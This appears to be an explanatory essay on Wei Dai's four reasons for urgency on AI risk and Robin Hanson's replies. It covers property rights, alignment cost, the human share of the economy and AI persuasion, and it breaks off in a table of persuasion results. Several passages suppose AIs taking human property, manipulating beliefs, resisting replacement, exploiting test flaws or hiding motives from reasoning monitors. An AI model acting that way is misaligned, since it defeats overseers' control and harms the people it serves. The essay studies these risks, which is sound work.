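# Wei Dai's "Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk" (2019)

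## Hanson's claim about sudden takeover and Dai's four answers

AI alignment means building AI systems whose goals match what people want. Since the 2000s, a research community has argued that this work is urgent because people might otherwise lose control of the future to machines more capable than they are. For years, its best-known argument was that one project's AI could improve so quickly that within weeks or months it could overpower everybody else. Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), a post of a few hundred words, gives four reasons for urgency that do not depend on such a sudden takeover.

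According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai has written for internet forums since 1994, first on the Cypherpunks mailing list and from 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI is a major topic. In the post, Dai answers Robin Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. Hanson had debated the takeover scenario at length on his blog in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk.

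### Hanson's post of August 2017

At the start of August 2017, Hanson wrote on the same blog that AI risk had become "something of an industry". He said he had searched a bit and, as far as he could tell, the "foom" scenario was "still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now". Foom is a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project improves so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world combined. Hanson describes it roughly as follows.

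1. A small team runs a single AI system. Team and system are both tiny on a world scale, in resources and in ability.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, its overall design, and performance improves greatly. (Or the system crosses some threshold past which a larger system gains ability far out of proportion to its size.)
3. With the improved system's help, the team quickly finds several more related innovations.
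4. Everyone else, rival AI teams included, improves much less over the same period.
5. The system becomes better than the whole rest of the world at one key task or more. Hanson's two candidates are stealing resources and innovating.
6. The system uses this advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. All of this takes hours to months.

Someone can believe that machines will soon far surpass people, and that a world full of them will grow much faster than ours, without believing in foom. Foom also requires step 4, in which one small team pulls ahead of everyone else working on the same problem.

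Hanson had been attacking that step for years. He asks what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is already innovating as hard as it can. He takes "intelligence" to be a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires many good mental modules, probably thousands for a system with broad abilities. On that view, there is no single place to improve it. He compares someone who believes in foom to a person in the year 1000 who hears that a powerful thing called "industry", made with iron and coal, is coming, and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

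This rests on a claim about lumpiness, Hanson's word for how far progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He reads the research on innovation as showing that most of the value usually comes from small advances. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human knowledge of Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance should change our view of AI progress about as much as one large earthquake changes our view of earthquakes. In 2018 he also proposed a check based on citations. Their distribution among papers has nearly the same shape in most fields, once one divides by the field's average, so if machine learning progressed in unusually big lumps, its citations should look unusual too. The check is weak because citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, and then the distribution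 would look the same however lumpy the field was. Hanson soon noted this possibility himself but thought it unlikely.

He held to his position in *Foom Update* (2022), where he called foom unlikely though not impossible. He wrote that the impressive AI systems of that spring had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He considered this only weak evidence because he thought broadly superhuman AI was still a long way off.

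Hanson's 2017 post argues that because foom is unlikely, AI risk work today has much less value to "society", by which he meant everyone outside the AI projects. The builders have their own reasons to keep control of what they build. The post leaves the case against foom for elsewhere. He thought that if no single system can overpower the rest, then law, competition, social norms and politics can restrain AIs much as they restrain firms. He allowed one other motive for the work, keeping all future generations under the tight control of the present one, but he considered that aim very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

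Low probability may not imply low value. Influence over the one system that ends up with all the power might be worth far more than influence spread thinly over many systems, and that could make up for the low probability. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, an essay on Magnus Vinding's website, questions this argument, partly because anyone seeking such influence may have to pick the winning system in advance and could easily pick the wrong one.

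On 4 August Hanson added a Twitter poll to his post, asking why AI risk might be a priority now. It offered three answers: foom, value drift ("default future has bad values") and collapse ("property rights fail"). So he was aware of at least two rival motives when he called foom the main one. When Dai later objected, Hanson said that by "main reason" he meant the best argument and was not sorting people by motive. Dai replied that the poll, which asked about motives, had left this unclear.

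### Dai's reply

Dai drafted the reply that same month and then left it in a folder for a year and a half. What brought it out was Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which appeared on 14 February 2019. Dai posted the draft the next day as it stood, with a note that it might have gained from more reasons, details and citations. The opening words "Robin Hanson recently wrote" therefore refer to the post of August 2017. The four reasons are these:

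1. Property rights will probably not hold up once AIs are far more capable than humans. So even if the intelligence explosion is global and no single AI wins, that "doesn't much reduce the urgency" of alignment work.
2. Aligned values and strong controls against value drift are an extra constraint on the design of an AI, and probably a very costly one, both to design and to run. If the first human-level AIs in use are not value aligned, aligned ones will find it very difficult to catch up and compete.
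3. AIs' control of the economy will grow, perhaps slowly on their time scale but quickly on ours. That leaves little time to solve value alignment before human values have only a very small share of the universe, even if property rights hold.
4. Once human-level AIs exist and the difficulty of value alignment is really obvious, superintelligent AIs may not be far behind, and these could probably bend people's beliefs and values with propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Without an equally capable, value-aligned AI as protector, Dai sees no way to secure one's own mind, even with secure property.

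Value alignment here means making an AI's goals match human values, which is a stronger requirement than making it obey or keeping it under control. Value drift is gradual change in the values of an AI or a society.

Dai does not discuss arms races between companies or states. The reason about cost comes closest because it involves competition. Whoever skips alignment gets a cheaper or more capable product. But the reason would also apply in an ordinary market without a race.

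Dai also designed the list so that some reasons hold even if others fail. The reasons about economic share and persuasion both grant, for the sake of argument, that property rights survive. A reader who thinks courts and contracts will cope with superhuman AIs has therefore answered one reason but not the others.

### Speed, leadership and jumps

Arguments about foom tend to merge three questions: how fast AI improves, whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, and whether progress comes in jumps. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Hanson, for example, expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to happen across the whole world at once. In this global intelligence explosion, AI abilities rise very fast in many competing projects, and none is far ahead. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would get far ahead.

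Jumps matter to that dispute because a large enough jump could give one team the lead, though if rivals can copy a breakthrough within weeks, the whole field jumps together. A dominant system could also arise without a jump, and *How Lumpy AI Services?* is largely about one way that could happen. In it, Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a large collection of narrow services, often from separate suppliers, each with a task too small to endanger the world. Lumpiness here means how wide a range of tasks is best done by a single system. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected a unified agent to outperform the collection of services at most tasks, because in deep learning, systems trained end to end have tended to outperform those that people assemble from parts. If Shah is right, large general systems could win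 on efficiency even if every advance toward them was small. Hanson thought this repeated the old mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry with one giant firm.

The questions are easy to confuse, and Hanson confused them too. In the comments under Dai's post, he rejected a forecast that gave human labour a substantial chance of being obsolete within twenty years. He wrote that such a big change so soon would need "a huge unprecedented foom-like lump of innovation". This assumes that rapid change requires a sudden jump, but many small steps in quick succession would also produce it. The forecast also included no claim about one project leading.

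None of Dai's four reasons requires a single leader or a sudden jump in capability, but they depend on speed to different degrees. The reason about economic share requires only that AIs' growth be quick by human standards, so it is compatible with a slow takeoff that runs over years or decades with visible stages. The reason about persuasion requires faster progress, with superintelligence following soon after human-level AI.

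Like Dai, other writers were arguing for AI risk without relying on a sudden jump. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that such arguments had recently become prominent. He cited Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who argued that misaligned AI could stop human values from determining the future even if progress was gradual.

### What "disjunctive" adds

A set of reasons is disjunctive if any one of them would support the conclusion even if the others failed. Kaj Sotala uses the word the same way in a book chapter on catastrophic AI risk, where any of several failures could lead to disaster. Each added reason strengthens a disjunctive case, though how much depends on whether the reasons are likely to fail together. Hanson's six-step foom scenario, by contrast, becomes less likely with each step because all the steps must hold.

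Dai gives no probabilities for the four reasons, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose each reason has a 20% chance of being sound. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which leaves about a 59% chance that at least one holds. If they always hold or fail together, that chance is 20%, the same as for a single reason.

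The truth is probably somewhere in between, because all four reasons seem to depend on alignment being hard. AIs that shared human values would not want to seize human property or corrupt human minds, and their growing share of the economy would not harm human values. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, that each reason has an independent 40% chance of holding if it is, and that none holds if it isn't. Each reason alone still has a 20% chance of holding, and the chance that at least one holds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 44%.

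The same assumptions also give the damage when a critic knocks out one of the four.

| Invented assumption | At least one of the four holds | At least one holds, once a critic has refuted one |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons are independent | 59% | 49% |
| All four need alignment to be hard | 44% | 29% |
| The reasons always hold or fail together | 20% | 0% |

In the middle row, the total falls by more than the failed reason contributed, because the failure is also some evidence that alignment is easy, which counts against the other three reasons. Evidence about the shared premise changes the total most: it rises to 87% if alignment is certainly hard and drops to zero if alignment is certainly easy.

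In *The main sources of AI risk?*, Dai and Kokotajlo (2019) present a longer list, which followed on 21 March 2019, partly to stress again that AI risk is disjunctive. Dai admits there that the list is not fully disjunctive, since some items are causes or subcategories of others. The four reasons overlap in the same way. High alignment cost is a reason to expect unaligned AIs, which might then bring about failed property rights, a shrinking economic share and mass persuasion.

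### Concern and urgency

Much of the disagreement depends on the word "now" at the end of Hanson's sentence. Concern about a harm means thinking it likely and serious, while urgency means thinking that work done now reduces the harm more than the same work done later. Hanson can accept much of the concern and still deny the urgency, because he expects later researchers to know more and have more to spend. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he held that spending now needs a compelling reason.

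Another example with invented numbers shows how the size of a risk differs from the urgency of working on it. Suppose a certain harm has a 10% chance of happening. A year of research today would lower that to 9%, while the same amount of research a decade from now, with the real systems available to study, would lower it to 7%. A 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty of reason for concern, but in this case it would be better to wait. If the decisive choices will instead be made within the decade, so that research after that achieves nothing, the work becomes urgent even though the harm is no more likely or severe than before.

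Dai presents all four answers as reasons for urgency, so each has to pass this second test as well as the first. Three of them make a claim about time. The reason about cost has a deadline, the arrival of the first human-level AIs, after which aligned systems struggle to catch up. According to the reasons about economic share and persuasion, people will have too little time to solve alignment once the trouble is plain. The reason about property rights includes no claim about time. It removes a reason to relax, since losing everything to many AIs is no better than losing it to one, but as Dai words it, work begun later might prevent the loss just as well.

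## Property rights and the human share of the economy

One of Dai's reasons for urgency is that human property rights might break down. Another is that people's share of the economy could become tiny even if those rights hold.

### How ownership could fail

Owning a house or shares means that registrars, judges, police and bank staff will act to keep them yours. Dai doesn't explain how AIs would undo this, but several ways are easy to imagine. AIs that run weapons and security systems could take things by force. AIs could also forge records or break into accounts. Those that draft statutes and advise legislators could change what the law counts as property, and people might sign away assets in contracts too complicated for them to understand. Persuasion is another route, but it falls under Dai's reason about beliefs and values. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies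 for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the end point as an economy in which AIs have captured all physical capital and set human incomes as they like, "potentially at zero".

Rivalry among AIs does not by itself close these routes. European countries were fierce competitors, but as Raemon (2025) recalls in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, they divided up Africa among themselves with little regard for what Africans wanted.

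Hanson thinks existing institutions can cope with AI because they already cope with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, he says, smarter, yet they stay largely under control without anyone having to approve their actions in advance or know their motives in detail. Victims can sue a rogue organisation and its managers, customers can leave, bystanders can punish it for breaking informal norms, and political coalitions can shut it out. Small organisations survive beside large ones. Hanson grants that wars, revolutions and theft still happen.

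But all of these controls depend on people. A general who wants to seize the banks needs soldiers who will go along, and a firm that cheats needs accountants who keep quiet. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thinking. This effect is easy to overlook because it has always been present. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and eventually to write, interpret and enforce the law as well. A person robbed by an AI might then need other AIs to hear the case and carry out the judgment, a situation for which Hanson's organisations offer no precedent.

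In a later post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson does consider AIs that run firms and armies. He expects each AI to face AI competitors and people to have AI advisors. He regards an AI that stopped answering to its firm's investors, or to the government whose army it ran, as staging a coup, which owners and governments already guard against. He adds that a firm's loss of control over its AI is mostly that firm's problem, and that liability insurance can cover accidents that hurt bystanders.

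The advisors help only if they act in their clients' interests. That requires alignment, or at least dependable obedience, so Hanson's reply works only if part of the problem Dai wants people to work on has been solved. Hanson could answer that sellers will make their advisors loyal anyway, since nobody wants an advisor who works for the other party.

Hanson's claim that the losses stay mostly inside the firm can be tested more formally with the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026). In the model, firms use AI agents that divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software. The agents' objectives include both the firm's profit and the test score. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable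 at the margin, so the agents have a reason to divert less. Competition here works as Hanson says it does. But Pinter also assumes that diversion across the whole economy raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. No single investor takes account of that risk, and because the loss would cut profits more than test scores, the risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

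When Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible numbers, their central estimates gave a single outcome with little diversion. Those numbers are guesses. The result also favors Hanson because Pinter's agents start out caring about their owners' profits, and they misuse computers without ever contesting who owns them.

### Would AIs want to keep human property safe?

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* relies on the AIs' own interests. He argues that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone who watches it has reason to fear being next. He would therefore give AIs property rights, so that they have a stake in the legal system. As evidence that property is hard to do without, he notes that the Nordic social democrats gave up on abolishing it before they gained power, and that even the Soviet Union came to accept limited property rights. Salib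 and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also favour contract and property rights for AIs. They think that by default people and AIs with conflicting goals would each do best by disempowering the other, and that secure rights would make peaceful trade the better option.

AIs may well want some system of property, but it is less clear whether that system would include people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Dos Capital* (2026) that AIs could coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's, as has often happened to groups with much wealth and little power. The fear of being next does little to deter this when everyone can see who belongs to the group being robbed, and AIs could easily tell themselves apart from humans.

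Pensioners are better evidence for Hanson's side. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it values little, especially the elderly, and see no law of nature that would end this. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old, which AIs would not. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could disrupt these transfers. The most extreme safeguard they discuss is giving each citizen some valuable machinery and a switch to shut it down, which would replace the power to strike.

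The case for worrying about property is therefore decent, mainly because the institutions that protect it have always had human staff. Dai's sentence gives no deadline, but Kulveit and colleagues come close to supplying one. They argue that people can reform institutions most easily while those institutions still need them, and that this leverage shrinks as AIs take over the work. This is a reason to act early on law and politics at least as much as on alignment, since they think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. The risk to property is a reason to care about alignment research, but it makes that research urgent only for someone who already expects AIs to replace most human staff before alignment work begun later could finish.

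### Growth on two clocks

Dai's argument about economic share depends on AIs experiencing more time than humans do over the same period. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would experience 14 calendar years, less than half a human career, as 1,400 years, which is about the time from the early Middle Ages to now.

An invented example shows how fast the shares can change. Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth and double it every year, while people own the other 99% and double theirs every 15 years (about 4.7% growth a year). After *t* years, AI wealth divided by human wealth is (1/99) × 2^(14*t*/15). The two are equal after about 7 years, and the human share falls to 1% after about 14.

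| Years | AI wealth | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | 125 | 80% |
| 7.1 | 137 | 137 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 157 | 13% |
| 14.2 | 18,800 | 191 | 1% |

Nobody steals anything in this example, and people end up almost twice as rich as they began. If AIs started with 0.1% of wealth instead of 1%, their wealth would overtake human wealth only three and a half years later. Slower growth would delay this much more. If AI wealth doubled every five years, overtaking human wealth would take about 50 years, and the human share would take about 99 years to fall to 1%.

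The example also assumes that the fast-growing wealth belongs to the AIs. As *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains, current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own assets. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for AI that does a worker's job but that people can own and accumulate like machines. If people own all the artificial labour, they also own what it earns, and the human share stays at 100% however fast the AIs multiply.

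For the same reason, a falling labour share is poor evidence for Dai's argument. It measures how income is split between labour and capital, and people own the capital. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share at around 60% for over a century, while Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that capital's share has lately risen to as much as 44% in US nonfarm business. None of that increase went to AIs. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, labour's share can fall to zero while people still own everything. The model has a separate variable for AIs' share of capital, which approaches 100% only in a scenario where AIs control their own earnings and invest them alongside people. That scenario is very close to Dai's, but the model assumes that AIs gain this control, either because companies grant it or AIs take it.

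### Can people stay the owners?

Trammell and Patel argue that if machines could do all the work, the wealth would end up with whoever starts out richest, saves the most and invests for long-run growth. They describe an extremely unequal future in which humans still own the wealth. Mowshowitz objects that they never defend the assumption that the owners will be human. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, those directed to seek the best returns will earn them and end up with all the capital. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning supports this conclusion, since an AI that spends nothing on itself would be the most patient saver.

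The fullest argument that people would lose their share of the economy peacefully is Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). Millidge compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the political system, but within one or two centuries they had lost most of their wealth and power relative to others, in many countries without violence. Wealth had moved into factories and railways. The new firms often started small and grew by reinvesting their profits, so landowners could not easily buy a share of them all. Owners also tend to know much less about a business than its managers do, and AI managers would widen that gap. People might therefore lose control of their companies well before they lost legal ownership.

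Millidge adds that even a small loss in each round of growth eventually leaves the original owners with almost nothing. If 1% of the value goes to newcomers each round, the owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate, however, the human share takes 69 rounds to halve and 458 to fall to 1%. The speed of the decline depends on the fraction lost per round and the length of a round. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically kept less than half of the value, and if they keep half, their share falls below 1% in seven rounds.

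Some commenters replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that kept their fortunes. A more damaging objection is that the share that aristocrats lost in the Industrial Revolution went to other people, who had their own ambitions. One commenter argued that if aligned AIs were fully competitive, people would keep most of the capital, as aristocrats would have done if a matching share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. So the argument about the human share depends heavily on how much alignment makes AIs less competitive, because people whose AIs are aligned but slow would still fall behind.

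Ordinary shopping could also move wealth to AIs. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a toy economy with two people and one AI, in which the AI spends whatever it earns on its own services. The people can earn back money they pay each other but not money they pay the AI, so in equilibrium they avoid the AI even when its service is the better deal at the time. With only two people, each bears a noticeable share of the loss. In an economy of billions, a buyer would get the full benefit of the better deal and bear almost none of the loss, so they would probably buy from the AI.

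### Does a smaller share matter?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay well off but no longer steer the economy, as in the table above. In the second, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. But the same bidding would make landowners rich. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of income today and expect that share to approach 100% if the economy nears its physical limits. Landowners would then hold what AIs most wanted, and would depend on their property rights more than ever.

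Hanson accepts relative decline as normal, writing that each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. The old can usually save enough for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts have not changed that. He sees the fear that AIs will drift from our values as a fear of change in general, like worries about immigration or rebellious youth. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls such an outcome "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose relative wealth and power without violence and without losing their rights. This nearly concedes Dai's factual point, and the remaining disagreement is about whether AIs are acceptable successors. Children get much of their character from their parents and culture, so handing the world to them is less risky than handing it to AIs whose values might be anything.

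The same issue came up briefly in the comments on Dai's post, where one commenter pointed to "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which machines quietly run the world economy for humanity's good. Dai took this to mean that AIs might turn out more moral than people without any special effort. He found that "somewhat plausible" but not something to expect. Neither gave evidence, and Dai's position requires only a serious chance that AIs' values turn out badly.

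Raemon goes further and argues that good values at the start would not be enough. He assumes a gradual takeoff, AIs that are somewhat nice, defences that stop any attempt at runaway self-improvement, something like property rights, and an Earth set aside for people, but not a full solution to alignment. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few lineages will try to grab as many resources as they can. Their descendants inherit both the trait and the resources. Once everything in the solar system has been claimed, selection favours these lineages over AIs that spend effort on being kind, and all of this happens at machine speed. Raemon guesses that most biological humans will die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

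He admits to a lot of uncertainty, and the argument has gaps. The AIs might foresee the problem and agree to prevent it, which Raemon accepts as a solution if they do it early enough. One commenter noted that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, people would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Another thought AIs might turn out aligned even though nobody could prove it beforehand. A third compared planners today to someone in 1712 who sees an early steam engine and tries to arrange a good outcome for everything that followed, up to nuclear weapons and Twitter. The comparison is a fair warning against detailed plans, but it doesn't weaken the selection pressure.

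If Raemon is right, safeguards have a real deadline, because they must be in place before the grabby lineages dominate. The table implies another deadline, about a decade after AIs hold 1% of wealth for themselves, and a share lost to a faster-growing rival is very hard to win back. Dai's argument about the human share of the economy therefore supports urgency better than his argument about property rights does. But the decade starts only when AIs begin to keep what they earn, and governments have some say over that. Refusing AIs legal ownership would delay that start, though it would hinder commerce somewhat, as long as the AIs that manage human assets still do what the owners want.

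## The cost of aligned AI and AI influence on beliefs and values

One of Dai's reasons for urgency concerns how much it costs to make AIs do what their owners want, which partly determines whether they will. His reason about persuasion also depends on this cost, because nobody will have an aligned AI to protect their mind if aligned AIs are too expensive to keep up with unaligned ones.

### What alignment could cost

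Alignment cost is the extra design effort, running expense or lost capability that comes with making an AI aligned. During design, researchers have to find a training method that gives an AI the right goals, test whether it worked, and hold the system back if it didn't. They may also have to give up methods that make an AI more capable but distort its goals. Once the AI is running, a second AI might have to monitor it, and it might have to wait for permission, turn down profitable work, or check that its values have not drifted as it learned.

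How much a cost affects competition depends on whether it slows growth. Suppose unaligned AIs double their output every year, and aligned AIs would do the same if not for one of three hypothetical costs.

| Cost of alignment | Output relative to unaligned AIs after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single delay of six weeks | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 20% more computing for every task, with equal growth | 83% | 83% | 83% |
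| Growth of 80% a year instead of 100% | 90% | 35% | 12% |

Aligned AIs could still compete despite a delay or a need for extra computing, but if they grow more slowly than their rivals, their share of resources will eventually shrink to almost nothing. Alignment would slow growth if, for example, people had to check each generation of AI before it could help build the next, while rivals skipped the check.

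Aligned AIs are also at a disadvantage if they start late. If unaligned AIs have already doubled in size every year for three years when the first aligned ones appear, they are eight times as large, and they will stay that far ahead if both grow at the same rate. To catch up, aligned AIs would have to grow faster despite a burden that unaligned AIs don't have. This is why the arrival of the first human-level AIs is a deadline in Dai's argument.

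However, the argument treats aligned and unaligned AIs as separate competitors. A company that runs an unaligned AI could retrain it or replace it with an aligned one and keep its customers, computers and revenue, so nobody would have to catch up. The deadline matters only if owners can't switch, because the AI resists or rivals would undercut them, or if they see no reason to switch.

### Do developers pay for control?

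One commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* objected that control is already part of AI design because "a completely uncontrollable AI is no good to anyone". In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm, which would soon notice and replace its scheduling AI if the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers. Buyers therefore demand control, and a low price does little to sell an AI that lacks it.

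But the same commenter called full value alignment a different and probably much harder problem. A scheduler can send taxis to the right places whatever it values, as long as the firm can check the results and switch it off. Its values start to matter when nobody can check the results or when it could stop the firm from switching it off. Owners also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, much as no investor in Pinter's model considers the risk to the whole economy.

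In 2026 developers did accept delays for the sake of control. In August, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

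OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 83% as much work as it would without monitoring, as in the second row of the table.

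OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this pause covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add design work to every such run.

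The commenter was therefore right that developers spend resources on control, and they spend a good deal. But monitoring and isolation limit what a misaligned model can do without changing its goals. OpenAI also extended its alignment training to make models more honest and less likely to exploit flaws in their tests, but the 20% covers only monitoring. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the danger had become visible and was affecting the company itself. An AI that had bad values but served its owner well would not give its owner that reason to act.

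Some of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which doesn't always reflect their real motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was aware of this and said OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their written reasoning. Any loss from this kind of restraint is harder to measure than the expense of computing, because it would be ability that a model never acquires. If the most capable designs turned out to reason in ways that people can't read, a developer who insisted on readable reasoning would fall behind.

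### A wait that applies to competitors too

A developer that slows down alone takes a risk. When OpenAI announced its August pause, its rival Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also later delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

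The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed training can start with better methods. Amodei was talking about position in a race, and a product that arrives six weeks late can still lose customers. Even so, the estimate suggests that a pause can set back AI capabilities by much less time than the pause lasts.

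Amodei accepts that competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes an opposing force. Amodei has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He is praising his own firm's strategy, but his account is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and that cost little to copy.

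He proposes a law to cover more expensive measures. Under the plan, as Lifland quotes it, developers could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version itself. If every developer has to wait, none of them loses much ground to the others by being cautious, which removes part of the disadvantage Dai expected aligned AIs to have.

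The proposal would be of limited help. A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A ninety-day wait would also give researchers enough time to run known tests on a new model, but not to invent value alignment if nobody has worked it out beforehand.

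Dai's argument about cost is a fairly good reason for urgency, though it is still a guess that value alignment will be "very costly". Developers have accepted delays of weeks and an overhead of about a fifth for the easier task of control. Research done now can affect how much value alignment costs when human-level AIs first go on sale. A cheap method available by then could become standard, and regulators could require it. After that, owners would have to be persuaded to replace systems that already make them money. The argument would fail if control turned out to be enough, or if owners could easily switch to aligned systems later.

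### How AIs might change what people believe and value

Dai lists propaganda, cults and philosophical arguments as ways superintelligent AIs could manipulate people, but doesn't give details. Propaganda mainly changes beliefs about the world, and an AI could tailor it to each person and adjust it after every reply. Cults surround recruits with friends who share the creed, which gives them a sense of belonging and makes it painful to leave. AIs could supply any number of such friends. A philosophical argument can change people's values directly by giving them a reason to revise those values. It may be the hardest of the three to guard against, because people who want to be right also want to hear good arguments.

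Property law offers no protection here. If an AI convinces someone that AIs deserve the world's wealth more than people do, that person can legally sign over everything they own.

In 2018 Dai had also described how AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values. He started from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that make a trained system give wildly wrong answers. He saw no reason to think human values did not have a similar weakness. People's values may be sensible only in a small range of situations and nearly random elsewhere. A helpful AI could push people out of that range by giving them power faster than their moral thinking could keep up, or by offering pleasures even harder to resist than social media. It could also produce, at their own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even honestly trying to find out what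 people like most could amount to searching for inputs that fool them.

One researcher replied that people can stop and reason explicitly, which has worked well in settings far from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that this is a safeguard but doubted that it would hold against much stronger pressure. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where humans had defeated it without AI. Another commenter asked why a superintelligent AI that shared our values wouldn't foresee the problem and avoid it. Dai answered that it might not be able to ask people what they want without influencing their answer. It might corrupt them despite trying hard not to if it were not cautious enough, but too much caution would leave it able to do little for them.

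This worry also weakens Dai's remedy. He wants an aligned AI to protect his mind, but an AI that filters what he reads and explains the world to him would have more influence over his values than any outside propagandist.

### What persuasion experiments have found

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them of an assigned position, and they rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

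| What participants did | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Read a 200-word message written by the model GPT-4o | 6.1 |
| Talked with GPT-4o | 9.0 |
| Talked with GPT-4o, measured again a month later | roughly 3 to 4 |
| Talked with an AI that combined the most persuasive methods (estimate) | 15.9 |
| The same, counting only people who disagreed at first | 26.1 |

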